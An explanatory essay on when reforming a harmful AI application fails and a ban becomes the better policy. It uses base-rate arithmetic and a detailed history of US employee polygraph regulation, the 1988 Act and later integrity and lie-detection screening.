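# When reforming a harmful AI application fails and a ban becomes the better policy

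## Reform, conditions and bans: what the choices are

An AI application is one particular use of artificial intelligence, such as software that ranks job applicants or compares a face on video with police photographs. Applications can do harm in ordinary, bureaucratic ways, as when Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him, according to Raji, Kumar and colleagues' *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). Once such harm comes to light, the organisation that runs the system, or a legislature or regulator above it, has to decide whether to change the system or stop using it. The decision concerns a single use, so a government can forbid emotion-reading software in classrooms without restricting other uses of AI.

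*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI harms. The most common was a public statement, which those responsible made in 51% of incidents. Developers changed the system's design in 10.57% and discontinued a product or feature in 4.43%, so redesign was more than twice as common as discontinuation. Law or organisational policy changed in 7.45%. These figures are approximate, because the repository relies on news coverage and a language model did most of the classification (it agreed with human coders on 87% of actions).

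### The options

Four of the options form a rough scale, from mildest to strictest:

- Reform is any change meant to keep a system in use while reducing its harm, such as better data, training, audits or rules. LinkedIn, for instance, added more diverse names to the data behind its name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias.
- Conditional deployment allows a use only if the operator meets stated requirements, such as testing, licensing, human review or limits on purpose. New York City requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and to publish audit results.
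- A moratorium forbids a use for a limited time or until a stated condition holds. In November 2026 New York's governor signed a law that will stop the sale of toys with AI chatbots for five years, starting after the holiday shopping season.
- A ban is a legal rule that forbids a use, with or without listed exceptions. The European Union's AI Act forbids emotion detection in workplaces and schools, a step that Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, credits partly to pressure from civil society groups.

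Abandonment is separate from this scale because it needs no law. The body that runs or controls a system decides to stop building or using it. Microsoft, for example, permanently shut down its chatbot Tay after several attempts to fix its offensive output failed. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that 24 of the 40 contested systems they studied had been abandoned. Abandonment can end an organisation's use of a system as completely as a ban would, but it doesn't bind anyone else, and the organisation may change its mind. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), who traced 43 disputes over AI systems in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, warn that similar systems can re-emerge after an owner drops one.

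The scale is only rough because a measure's scope matters as much as its type. New York City's hiring law does not make employers act on a bad audit, so a firm that voluntarily rebuilds its hiring software may do more than the law requires. The state's ban on AI chatbot toys is temporary but broad. It covers manufacture and distribution as well as sale, and a violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a local news report. A permanent ban with wide exceptions could easily be less restrictive.

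Everyday usage also blurs the terms. King (2026) calls the toy law a ban in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, while the bill's sponsor calls it a moratorium in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026). The difference matters because a moratorium's end date forces lawmakers to look at the evidence again. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, made the same distinction in 2021, according to UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021). She wanted moratoriums on AI systems until adequate safeguards existed, and bans on applications that nobody could use in compliance with human rights law. Her position assumes that safeguards can fix some harmful systems but not others, so policymakers have to identify the fault before choosing between the two measures.

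### Faults in the build, the use and the task

Raji and colleagues examined 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021 to identify what had gone wrong with the technology itself. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, some had engineering flaws, some broke down after deployment, and some came with false claims about what they could do. When choosing between reform and a ban, it is useful to ask whether the fault lies in how the system was built, how it is used or the task itself.

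Idaho's disability benefits algorithm was faulty because of how it was built. In 2011 the state set out to calculate by algorithm how much help from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, each person with a developmental or intellectual disability could receive. When people reported sudden, drastic cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret, but a class action lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. The developers had started from historical records with so many entry errors that they discarded two-thirds of them, then built the formula on the rest, though setting a care budget did not require such poor data.

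In Las Vegas, the problem was how police used facial recognition. In one year, almost half of their searches used photographs unsuitable for the software, which greatly raised the odds of a false match. Better software would have helped only so far while officers kept submitting poor photographs. Claims of misuse need some care, however, because Pi and colleagues found that organisations often blame human operators to protect a tool's reputation, although the blame is sometimes fair.

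A task can have two kinds of fault. The first is that nobody can do it. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could infer criminality from a face, and critics replied that the only link between appearance and crime is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. Raji and colleagues see a more practical obstacle to predicting where crime will happen. They argue that an accurate record of when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist", because victims report unevenly and police record the crimes they look for. The second kind of fault is that the task may be possible but should not be done. In several of the disputes that Pi and colleagues followed, opponents of public surveillance and military AI argued that the use is wrong however well the system performs.

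Developers can repair a fault in the build because the owner controls everything that has to change. They can replace the data, correct the code and test the result on fresh cases. A fault in the use is harder to repair because many people in many offices have to change their behaviour. Training and rules work if staff follow them, and designers can sometimes help by making the software reject unsuitable photographs, but a police force that ignored the first set of instructions may well ignore the second. Repair can't fix a fault in the task, because more records of the same kind have the same gap and a better model only predicts the flawed records more closely. If the objection is to the purpose, greater accuracy can make the application more harmful.

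People disagree about which kind of fault they are looking at. Sharma uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems whose task nobody could ever perform, and grants that the usual examples are contentious. Raji and colleagues concede that arguments against a whole task can rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, which makes them hard to use without evidence of more ordinary failures as well. Impossibility can also depend on place. Raji and colleagues say some medical predictions that fail in the United States might succeed elsewhere, partly because American health records serve billing and are split across providers. Similarly, a bad proxy, meaning a recorded quantity that is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, is a fault in the build if a better record exists and a fault in the task if none exists or could exist.

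The broadest claim of this sort concerns predictions about individual people. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight influential systems that predict a person's future, such as re-arrest or dropping out of college, and base a decision on the prediction. It lists seven recurring flaws that a design change cannot easily fix, including poor proxies, the limits of predicting social outcomes, and the lack of a workable way to appeal. Instead of a ban, it proposes treating such systems as illegitimate by default until their developers show how they avoid the flaws. A later field experiment in selective college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), tested a related worry, that an arbitrary choice between two models would determine who gets in, and found no sign of it. The result does not resolve the seven flaws, but it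 shows that at least some of the harms critics expect from prediction can be tested and may turn out to be absent.

### Why an accurate test can be mostly wrong

A fault in the task can hide behind a good accuracy figure. This happens above all in screening, which means testing many people with no specific incident in view. Three terms are needed to see why. The base rate is how common the thing being looked for is among the people or places tested. A false positive is a person or place wrongly flagged. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged, which is what someone facing an accusation would most want to know. The formula is:

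PPV = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate, S is the share of true cases the test flags, and F is the share of innocent cases it flags. The top of the fraction is the true cases flagged, and the bottom is everyone flagged, true and innocent.

A hypothetical benefits office runs 10,000 claims through a fraud test, and one claim in 100 is fraudulent. The test flags 90% of fraudulent claims and clears 90% of honest ones. It therefore catches 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims but also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged claims are fraudulent, a PPV of about 8%, so eleven of every twelve accusations are false. An office that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of claims, which makes accuracy alone a poor measure when fraud is this rare.

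The same arithmetic with other figures, always for 10,000 claims:

| Base rate | Accuracy both ways | True cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

Reforming the test can improve S and F but not the base rate, p. At a base rate of one in 100, the office would have to cut wrongful flags from 10% of honest claims to about 0.9% for half its accusations to be right. If staff instead ran the test only on claims that already looked suspicious for some independent reason, the base rate among tested claims would rise and the same software would produce far fewer false accusations. So limiting a test's purpose, which is a form of conditional deployment, can sometimes make it usable even when it is too unreliable for general screening.

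Base rates cause problems in real cases too. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that scores defendants before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds were therefore badly off there, and Wang and colleagues report that too many people stayed in detention as a result. Recalibrating the tool locally could fix part of this, but violent reoffending would still be rare.

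Developers also choose how to trade S against F, and that choice can harm innocent people. After the BBC uncovered cheating in English exams that foreign students in Britain took for their visas, the testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat the exam for others. It marked 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were taken honestly. Such a wide range means nobody knew the PPV when the cancellations began.

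### Two ways to err

A government or an owner can make the mistake of banning a system that could have been repaired. In 2014, Nest Labs' smoke and carbon monoxide detector was recalled because a feature that let people silence it with a wave lacked a failsafe and could switch the alarm off by accident. A ban on such detectors would have removed the fault, but it would also have taken the alarm out of people's homes. Mistakes like this are hard to see afterwards because nobody records whom a banned system would have helped. Organisations also use a substitute for the banned system, and the substitute has faults of its own. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set home-care hours for disabled people, officials defended it as "much more objective" than the human assessors it had replaced.

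The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), a human rights treaty, requires states to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its explanatory report reserves such measures for unacceptable risks and suggests that states first examine whether any mitigation is available. It also says that states should review a ban and be able to reverse it.

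The opposite mistake is to spend years repairing a system that should have been stopped. In Arkansas, nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial part of their care hours. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. According to Johnson and colleagues, that took three years and a state court ruling, against resistance from officials. Idaho's case is longer and in one way more troubling, because the fault was in how the system was built and could have been fixed. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace its formula. By 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully done so. Pi and colleagues list delay among the standard ways institutions respond to a challenge, along with making exceptions for individual complainants while leaving the system unchanged. Even when a fault can be repaired in principle, the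 people exposed to it may therefore be better off if the system is stopped early.

The cases that follow, from lie-detector tests for employees to AI that prescribes medicine, include successful repairs, uses that continue under conditions, and failures that ended in abandonment or a ban. Because they were selected deliberately, the share of failures among them is not an estimate of how often reform fails.

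## Employee polygraph testing in the United States, from licensing to the 1988 ban

From the 1960s to the 1980s, American employers gave lie-detector tests to growing numbers of workers and job applicants. Most states responded by regulating the tests. In 1988 Congress concluded that regulation had not worked and banned most private employers from using the tests to screen people. Congress faced the same choice between reform and a ban that arises with harmful AI applications, and it left a detailed record of the arguments on both sides.

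### How an examiner reaches a verdict

A polygraph examiner wraps a blood pressure cuff around the person's upper arm, straps two tubes around the chest and abdomen to track breathing, and attaches electrodes to the fingers to detect sweating. The machine records the changes on a moving chart while the examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Few people doubt that it measures these changes accurately.

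Anger, fear, shame and surprise can all produce the bodily changes that a polygraph records. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that no known bodily response is unique to lying. An examiner therefore has to infer whether a person is lying from the pattern of their reactions to different questions.

Most tests of job applicants used the relevant-irrelevant method. The examiner mixes relevant questions, such as whether the applicant has stolen merchandise from an employer in the past five years, with neutral ones, such as whether today is Tuesday. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of deception. But honest applicants can tell which questions affect whether they are hired, and may react to them out of nerves.

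For a known event, such as the theft of $750 from an office, examiners mostly used the control-question method. The examiner asks about the theft and also about something deliberately vague that covers many years, such as whether the employee stole anything from a workplace before the age of 25. Most people have done something of the kind, but the examiner steers them towards answering no to this control question. In theory, an innocent employee worries more about the control question, while the thief worries more about the $750. Under one common scoring system, the examiner pairs each question about the theft with a control question, then gives the pair plus points if the control question gets the stronger reaction and minus points if the theft question does. The examiner classifies an employee with a high total as truthful and one with a low total as deceptive, and treats anything in between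 as inconclusive.

The method works only if the employee believes in the machine and cannot tell which questions are the controls. To build that belief, many examiners ask the employee to pick a card, which the examiner then identifies from the chart. Some secretly mark the cards to be sure of getting it right. In *Polygraphs in Employment*, a survey of state laws, Zafran and Stickle (1984) noted that the method cannot be used on job applicants, because it requires a specific act to investigate. The polygraph firm John E. Reid & Associates did ask applicants what it called control questions, but the Office of Technology Assessment could not see how they differed from the relevant questions.

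### More tests and more rules

Estimates put employment polygraph tests at 200,000 to 300,000 a year in 1965 and at more than a million by 1981. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) gave a figure of over two million polygraph tests of all kinds a year, most of them for private employers. These numbers are all estimates. The 1981 figure assumes that each of about 7,000 examiners gave at least one test a day, and the Office of Technology Assessment cited a much lower estimate of 300,000 employment tests a year. William Scheve, president of the American Polygraph Association, objected that nobody kept a central register, but he also spoke of employers' increasing use of the test. It is therefore more certain that testing grew than by how much.

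Employers liked the polygraph because it was quick and cheap. A typical test cost $25 to $50 in 1979. Shops, banks and warehouses lost money to employee theft, and a background check took longer and would miss a thief who had never been caught.

States tried to make the tests fairer. By the mid-1980s, according to Zafran and Stickle, 28 states licensed polygraph examiners and 22 restricted employers' use of the test. Only six had neither kind of law. Most licensing states also set minimum standards for the machine, such as recording both blood pressure and breathing.

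Licensing aimed to raise the quality of examiners, and there was some evidence that quality mattered. In a 1971 study of ten examiners, seven with more than a year's experience were right in 91.4% of diagnoses, while three still in training were right in 79.19%. This was the reformers' best evidence, but the study was small, and one of its two authors, John Reid, had developed the control-question method and founded a college that taught it. The training rules were also loose. Of the 28 licensing states, 17 asked for a college degree, but 14 of those accepted several years' experience in investigation or polygraph work instead. Only 18 required an internship, usually of six months.

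Several states also prohibited examiners from asking about religion, politics, sex or union membership. These rules were usually part of the licensing laws, so an examiner who broke them could lose their licence, while the employer who had ordered the test faced no penalty.

The most common restriction barred employers from requiring a test but still let them request one. Wisconsin added a rule that the employee must consent in writing, and California made employers state in writing that the employee could refuse. Zafran and Stickle thought such consent meant little, since an employee who refuses looks guilty. New Jersey's courts took a similar view. The state's law forbade employers even to "influence" someone to take a test, and in *State v. Vornado* (1978) a court held an employer guilty although the employee had never taken one. Few states went that far. Some employers avoided the weaker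 laws by telling a suspected worker that they would not dismiss anyone who found a way to demonstrate innocence.

Licensing may even have encouraged testing. A survey of 143 firms found that employers in licensing states were more likely to use the polygraph. Zafran and Stickle argued that a state licence gave the test an undeserved appearance of validity. The survey does not prove that licensing increased testing, because states may have licensed examiners where testing was already common.

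### Why Congress judged that reform had failed

The strongest argument against screening was the lack of evidence that it was valid. In its 1983 review, the Office of Technology Assessment found meaningful evidence for the polygraph only in investigations of specific criminal incidents. The review's final chapter, *Conclusions*, reported that in ten field studies of the control-question method, examiners correctly identified an average of 86.3% of guilty people and wrongly flagged an average of 19.1% of innocent ones. The false positive rate ranged from zero to 75% across the studies. The office found only four relevant studies of screening, all with serious limitations, and none established that it worked.

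The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources reached the same view of the tests employers actually gave, which often lasted no more than 15 minutes. F. Lee Bailey, a well-known lawyer who supported the polygraph, told the committee that such short sessions were not polygraph tests and that a proper test would take several hours.

The committee also calculated that if a test were 95% accurate, which it called extraordinary, the examiner would label 47 innocent people guilty for every 1,000 people tested. The report did not state how many of the 1,000 were guilty, but the figure implies 50, since 5% of the remaining 950 is 47.5. The Office of Technology Assessment had worked through the same example and added that the test would catch about 47 of the 50 guilty people, so half of everyone flagged would be innocent.

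The same calculation shows what better training could achieve. The table keeps the 5% guilt rate and applies the accuracy of experienced examiners, that of trainees, and the average from field studies. The assumption that these accuracies would hold in screening is generous.

| Accuracy assumed | Guilty people flagged (of 50) | Innocent people flagged (of 950) | Flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
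| 95% for everyone | 47 | 47 | 50% |
| 91.4%, experienced examiners | 46 | 82 | 36% |
| 79.19%, trainees | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| Field-study averages | 43 | 181 | 19% |

Replacing trainees with experienced examiners would have spared more than half of the wrongly accused, but nearly two in three of the people flagged would still have been innocent.

All these shares would rise with the guilt rate, which nobody knew. If 30% of those tested were guilty, a 95% accurate test would be right about almost nine in ten of the people it flagged. The trade could point to signs of a high rate, such as the Florida State Police having rejected 60% of 2,711 applicants because of what they confessed during polygraph tests. But a high guilt rate helps only if the test is accurate, and nobody had shown that it was accurate for screening.

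Employers could also easily evade state regulation. By the committee's count in 1988, 12 states and the District of Columbia stopped most private employers from requiring or requesting a test, ten let them request a test but not require one, 19 only licensed examiners or regulated the tests, and nine had no law. A company in the District of Columbia could not ask an employee to take a test, but it could transfer the employee to a branch in Virginia and dismiss them there for refusing one. One man who applied for a sales job in Maryland declined a test, and the company told him it would assign him to a Virginia store, where he would have to take one. He then took the test in Maryland, from a Virginia examiner.

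New York's attorney general, Robert Abrams, described the same evasion at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, published as *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1987). Requiring a test was a crime in New Jersey, so employers there sent workers for testing in New York, which had no polygraph law. New Jersey had prosecuted six such cases in two years, and Abrams believed many more went undetected.

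Enforcement was weak within states as well. Most violations were misdemeanours with fines of $1,000 or less, and Maryland's fine was $100. In only four states in 1984 could employers face both civil and criminal penalties. Workers seldom complained to the licensing boards. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, received 999 complaints about polygraph tests in 21 states whose boards together reported 35. Scheve replied that some complaints are frivolous and that most boards did a good job. Even so, the gap suggests that few workers knew of the boards or expected help from them.

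Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills to ban, restrict or regulate employee polygraph testing since the early 1970s. In 1986 the House passed a ban on private-sector testing with exemptions for five industries, but the session ended before the Senate could vote.

The committee also considered what employers would lose. It received no evidence that employee theft was higher in states with a total ban than in states where testing was common. This does not show that losses were equal, because nobody had made a proper comparison and some workers in states with bans were tested despite the law. Still, the companies that wanted to keep the polygraph had the best access to figures on theft. A witness for the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said that a House subcommittee had asked industries seeking exemptions for such evidence and received none.

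### The trade's reply

The American Polygraph Association agreed that abuses occurred but blamed a few unskilled or unethical examiners. Scheve asked the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources for strict federal standards for training and practice instead of a ban. His association supported a House bill that would have restricted questions, kept results confidential and stopped employers from hiring or firing people based solely on an examiner's opinion.

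A uniform federal standard was a serious alternative because Congress had never tried one, and it could have stopped employers from seeking out lenient states just as well as a ban could. Evasion was therefore a reason for some federal law, but the case for banning screening depended on whether anyone could do it accurately.

Scheve claimed that the polygraph was about 90% accurate when a competent examiner reached a conclusion, and that false positives hardly occurred in practice. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tested 13,595 people since 1981 and found only 17 to be deceptive. If the test had wrongly flagged 5% of innocent people, about 680 would have failed. These figures show that a testing programme need not accuse many people. But examiners can achieve that by failing almost nobody, in which case they will miss guilty people, and the agency's figures don't show how many it missed.

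Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the committee, asked why private examiners failed so many more people. Scheve later answered by letter that the government tested only for espionage and sabotage, while private examiners tested for theft and drug use, and that the country had more thieves and drug users than spies. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the government's record is little evidence of how private screening performed.

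The trade's most practical argument was that the polygraph produced confessions, and even critics accepted that it did. John Beary, a doctor who spoke for the American Medical Association, called the machine an "electronic scarecrow" and said that the effect did not depend on whether it was plugged in. A confession obtained by fear can be useful even if the test is invalid, but it can also be false. Abrams told the committee about a 16-year-old girl who confessed to stealing money after two and a half hours attached to a polygraph in the basement of her workplace, although no money was missing.

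Scheve also objected that without the polygraph, jobs would go to people with steady work records and local ties, which could hurt black and Hispanic applicants. The committee accepted that employers would need alternatives, some cheaper and some more expensive, but it did not examine whether those would be fairer. On the other side, Abrams reported complaints about an examiner who consistently failed black people at a much higher rate than white people.

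### A ban on screening and conditions for investigations

In February 1988, the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources approved a bill that would ban employers from using polygraphs to screen job applicants, which made up about 70% of their tests, or to test existing staff at random, which made up another 15%. The remaining 15% of tests concerned specific incidents. The committee saw some evidence that these were valid, so the bill would allow them under conditions.

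An employer could request such a test only while investigating a loss or injury to the business, and only from an employee who had access to the property and whom the employer reasonably suspected. The employer also had to report the incident to the police, an insurer or a regulator, or sign a statement of the details. The employee could see the questions in advance and stop the test at any time. A test had to last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner could give no more than five a day.

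Requiring reasonable suspicion raises the base rate of guilt among the people tested, and requiring a specific incident lets the examiner compare responses to control questions with responses to questions about that incident. The committee still did not trust the result by itself, so an employer could not punish someone for failing or refusing a test without additional evidence. This protection was weak, however, because the evidence of access and suspicion that justified the request could also serve as the additional evidence.

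The committee defined "lie detector" broadly enough to cover future devices. The exemption for investigations covered only the polygraph, so even after a theft, employers could not use voice stress analysers, which supposedly detect lies from speech. The bill left out written honesty tests because the committee had heard few complaints about them.

The Senate's bill limited the ban by type of test, which won over some of the polygraph's users. Associations of bankers, retailers, restaurants and railways supported it after opposing the House bill, which banned private testing in all but two industries.

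The committee approved the bill 13 to 3, and two of the dissenters gave their reasons. Dan Quayle had no faith in the polygraph and agreed that it led to many unfair decisions, but he objected to federal control over hiring. He asked what would stop Congress, if it banned one imperfect test, from banning personality tests, written honesty tests or psychologists' evaluations. He thought the lack of complaints about those methods was a poor reason to leave them alone.

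Strom Thurmond argued that the Constitution left the matter to the states, and that they were dealing with it. He counted 44 states with polygraph laws (the committee's figures imply 41) and said that 33 had addressed the issue since 1980. He wanted much more evidence on how regulation and bans had worked in different states before Congress overrode their laws. This was reasonable, because the committee's comparison of losses rested on little evidence. But leaving the matter to the states would not have solved the border problem, for which he offered no solution.

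Both men objected to a double standard. The bill exempted federal, state and local governments as employers and let security agencies test certain contractors. Quayle asked why the polygraph should be reliable for the Central Intelligence Agency's contractors but not for companies that guarded airports against terrorists. The committee answered that the Constitution already protected public employees, that the Defense Department's rules were far stricter than any state's, and that security agencies never relied on the results without other evidence. These are reasons to expect less abuse, but they do not make screening more accurate, and the 1983 review that the committee relied on had examined the government's own plans to expand screening. Federal agencies kept screening staff after 1988, and a National Research Council study criticised the practice in 2003.

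### What Congress enacted

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* kept the division between screening and investigation but added exemptions for two industries and weakened the rules for examiners.

| | Senate committee's bill | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by most private employers | Banned | Banned |
| Tests about a specific loss | Allowed under conditions | Allowed under conditions |
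| Security firms | No exemption | May test applicants for jobs protecting sensitive sites, cash and similar assets |
| Drug manufacturers, distributors and dispensers | No exemption | May test applicants with direct access to controlled drugs, and staff with access during an investigation |
| Government employers | Exempt | Exempt |
| Examiners | Approved course, six-month internship, $50,000 bond or insurance | State licence if the state requires one, $50,000 bond or insurance |

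The industry exemptions departed from the reasoning of the committee, which had praised its own bill for distinguishing tests by their validity rather than by the industry that used them. The Act allows screening of applicants for guard and drug-handling jobs, although nobody had shown that the polygraph was more accurate for them. A drug company conducting an investigation needs proof that an employee had access, but not reasonable suspicion of that employee. Employers in these industries may not use a failed or refused test as the sole basis for a decision, but it can still be the deciding factor.

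New Jersey had already added a similar exemption to its own polygraph law. In 1974 a company that dispensed drugs asked the state's courts to exempt its business, and lost. The industry then turned to the legislature, which granted an exemption in 1983. Zafran and Stickle warned at the time that other industries could make an equally good case for one. Industries with valuable or dangerous goods have the strongest reasons to want a screening test, whether or not the test works.

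States had earlier tried to reform testing by licensing examiners, but the U.S. Congress set no training requirement for examiners who give the permitted tests in states without licensing. It kept most of the Senate bill's other protections for employees, including the limits on questions and the minimum test length of 90 minutes.

The Act provides much stronger enforcement than most state laws did. An employer who breaks it faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and the worker can sue for reinstatement and lost pay. Workers can sign away these rights only when settling a case. Stricter state laws and union agreements still apply to private employers, so the Act sets a national minimum. A company that sends an applicant to another state for a screening test still breaks federal law.

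## Lie and emotion detection after the 1988 ban

After the 1988 Act stopped most private employers from screening people with a polygraph, many turned to written questionnaires to predict which applicants would steal. The federal government, which Congress had exempted, later gave polygraph tests to more of its own staff, and software firms began to sell programs that judge people by their faces and voices.

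### Written tests in place of the polygraph

An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to identify job applicants who are likely to steal or otherwise misbehave at work. Some tests ask openly about theft, for example whether it is stealing to take small items home from work. Others disguise their purpose with questions such as "how often do you blush?" Such tests existed by the 1920s, but for decades employers seldom used them. FindLaw, a legal information website, gives an estimate of up to five million tests a year by 1990. That year the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the polygraph ban had boosted integrity testing.

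The office looked at studies in which employers hired everyone who took a test, whatever their score, and later checked who had stolen. At most 6% of those who passed were found to have stolen. Among those who failed, 73% to 97% were not found to have stolen, which gives a positive predictive value of 3% to 27%.

Test publishers replied that employers catch few thieves, so many people who seemed honest may not have been. The office's report, which the American Polygraph Association (1990) reprinted in its journal, cited a survey that partly supports this. In retail, 35% of employees admitted to some offence against their employer's property. Most of these had misused a staff discount, and only 6.6% of employees had taken merchandise, so how accurate the tests look depends on what counts as stealing.

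The office judged the research too weak to show that the tests reliably predict dishonesty. Test publishers had paid for or carried out most of it, and independent researchers had not repeated it. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, objected that the office's report could mislead businesses and state legislatures.

The tests could also shut an honest person out of many jobs. If one interviewer misjudges an honest applicant, the next may not, but a test that gives consistent scores will reject the same applicant at every firm that uses it. Between 30% and 60% of applicants failed.

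Later researchers measured validity as a correlation, where 0 means a score predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met professional standards and found a correlation of only 0.15 for job performance. The figure was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

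Integrity test scores had a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct at work, which the tests are meant to predict. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Some of that gap may arise because people who are candid on the test are also candid in the survey afterwards, though records also miss a lot of misconduct. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, could not establish why the two analyses produced different results, because the estimates in both were not documented in enough detail.

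Integrity tests therefore seem to have some predictive value, but a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in recorded misconduct. No federal law regulates them. Rhode Island, one of the few states that restrict them, only bars employers from using them as the primary basis for an employment decision. The 1988 ban ended an intimidating procedure, but employers could still reject honest applicants on weak evidence.

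### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The most thorough study of the polygraph screening that Congress did not ban is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, commissioned it. The council's committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that such tests detect lying "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

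It also concluded that screening is almost certainly less accurate than testing about a specific incident. In screening, an examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information. Two people who once committed the same minor lapse may understand that question differently and react differently.

The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected any real polygraph screening to achieve. At that level, a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. Examiners must also decide how suspicious a chart has to look before they fail someone, and the committee worked through a sensitive threshold and a lenient one.

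| Setting | Spies who fail (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 5% |

At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail the test and eight of them are spies, a positive predictive value of about one in 200. The test wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees, and that rate would have to drop to 0.08% for half of the failures to be spies. At the lenient setting, almost all loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies.

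The same kind of test does far better on suspects. The National Research Council considered a less accurate polygraph, with an index of 0.80 and a setting that catches half of all liars. It calculated that 81% of the people who failed would be guilty if half of those tested were guilty, compared with 0.4% if one in 1,000 were.

The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" for the Energy Department and did not expect reform to help much. It thought further investment in technique would bring only modest gains because the bodily responses are ambiguous. Computer scoring of the charts was the most promising improvement of the time, but nobody had shown it was more accurate than traditional scoring.

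### The Energy Department's retreat

The Department of Energy began polygraph screening in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department first tested about 800 people. That autumn Congress ordered it to cover 13,000. Bill Richardson, then Energy Secretary, said that testing 800 was enough, but Congress widened the programme again in 2000. Scientists at the laboratories kept attacking the test's validity, and in 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the programme and take account of the National Research Council's forthcoming study.

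The department first responded, in April 2003, by continuing to screen. Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, argued that this was compatible with the study because a failed test only triggered an investigation. The committee had said that agencies should use results this way if they screened at all, but also that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it. Abraham's plan could have covered more than 20,000 people. Senators Jeff Bingaman and Pete Domenici, the senior Democrat and Republican on the energy committee, criticised it.

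The department narrowed its testing in stages. Its final rule, in 2006, required a test only when there were signs of suspicious activity (such as unreported contact with a foreign power), when investigators were looking into a specific incident, when another agency asked for one, or when an employee was randomly selected. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people the following year. It had to record every test on video, and it could not deny anyone access to secrets solely because of a test result.

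This was conditional deployment. Requiring a specific cause addressed the main weakness the committee had identified, because it raised the base rate among the people tested. The department kept random selection, which does not raise the base rate, because it hoped the chance of a test would deter people from giving away secrets.

### Admissions and deterrence

One argument for polygraph screening is that the test is accurate. The American Polygraph Association points to 80 studies since 1980 that found accuracy between 80% and 98%. It sees no reason why accuracy would be much lower in screening, since the body's responses are the same. But most of those studies concerned specific incidents, and the association concedes that there is little evidence on screening, which it blames on a lack of research funding. The Central Intelligence Agency has cited classified research, which outsiders cannot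 assess.

The better argument for polygraph screening is that it can be useful even if the test is inaccurate. As the trade had argued before the ban, the test produces confessions. People who expect a test may also behave well or never apply for a sensitive job. National Security Agency staff who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted than about the test results. The National Research Council accepted that screening may be useful in this way, though it found no direct scientific evidence of how useful.

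The committee also found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real. Confessions therefore do not make a failed test good evidence against someone who confesses nothing. The committee worried that security staff who trusted the polygraph would relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigation of employees, which would make a spy who had passed the test safer than before. Spies also have the strongest reason to learn how to beat the test.

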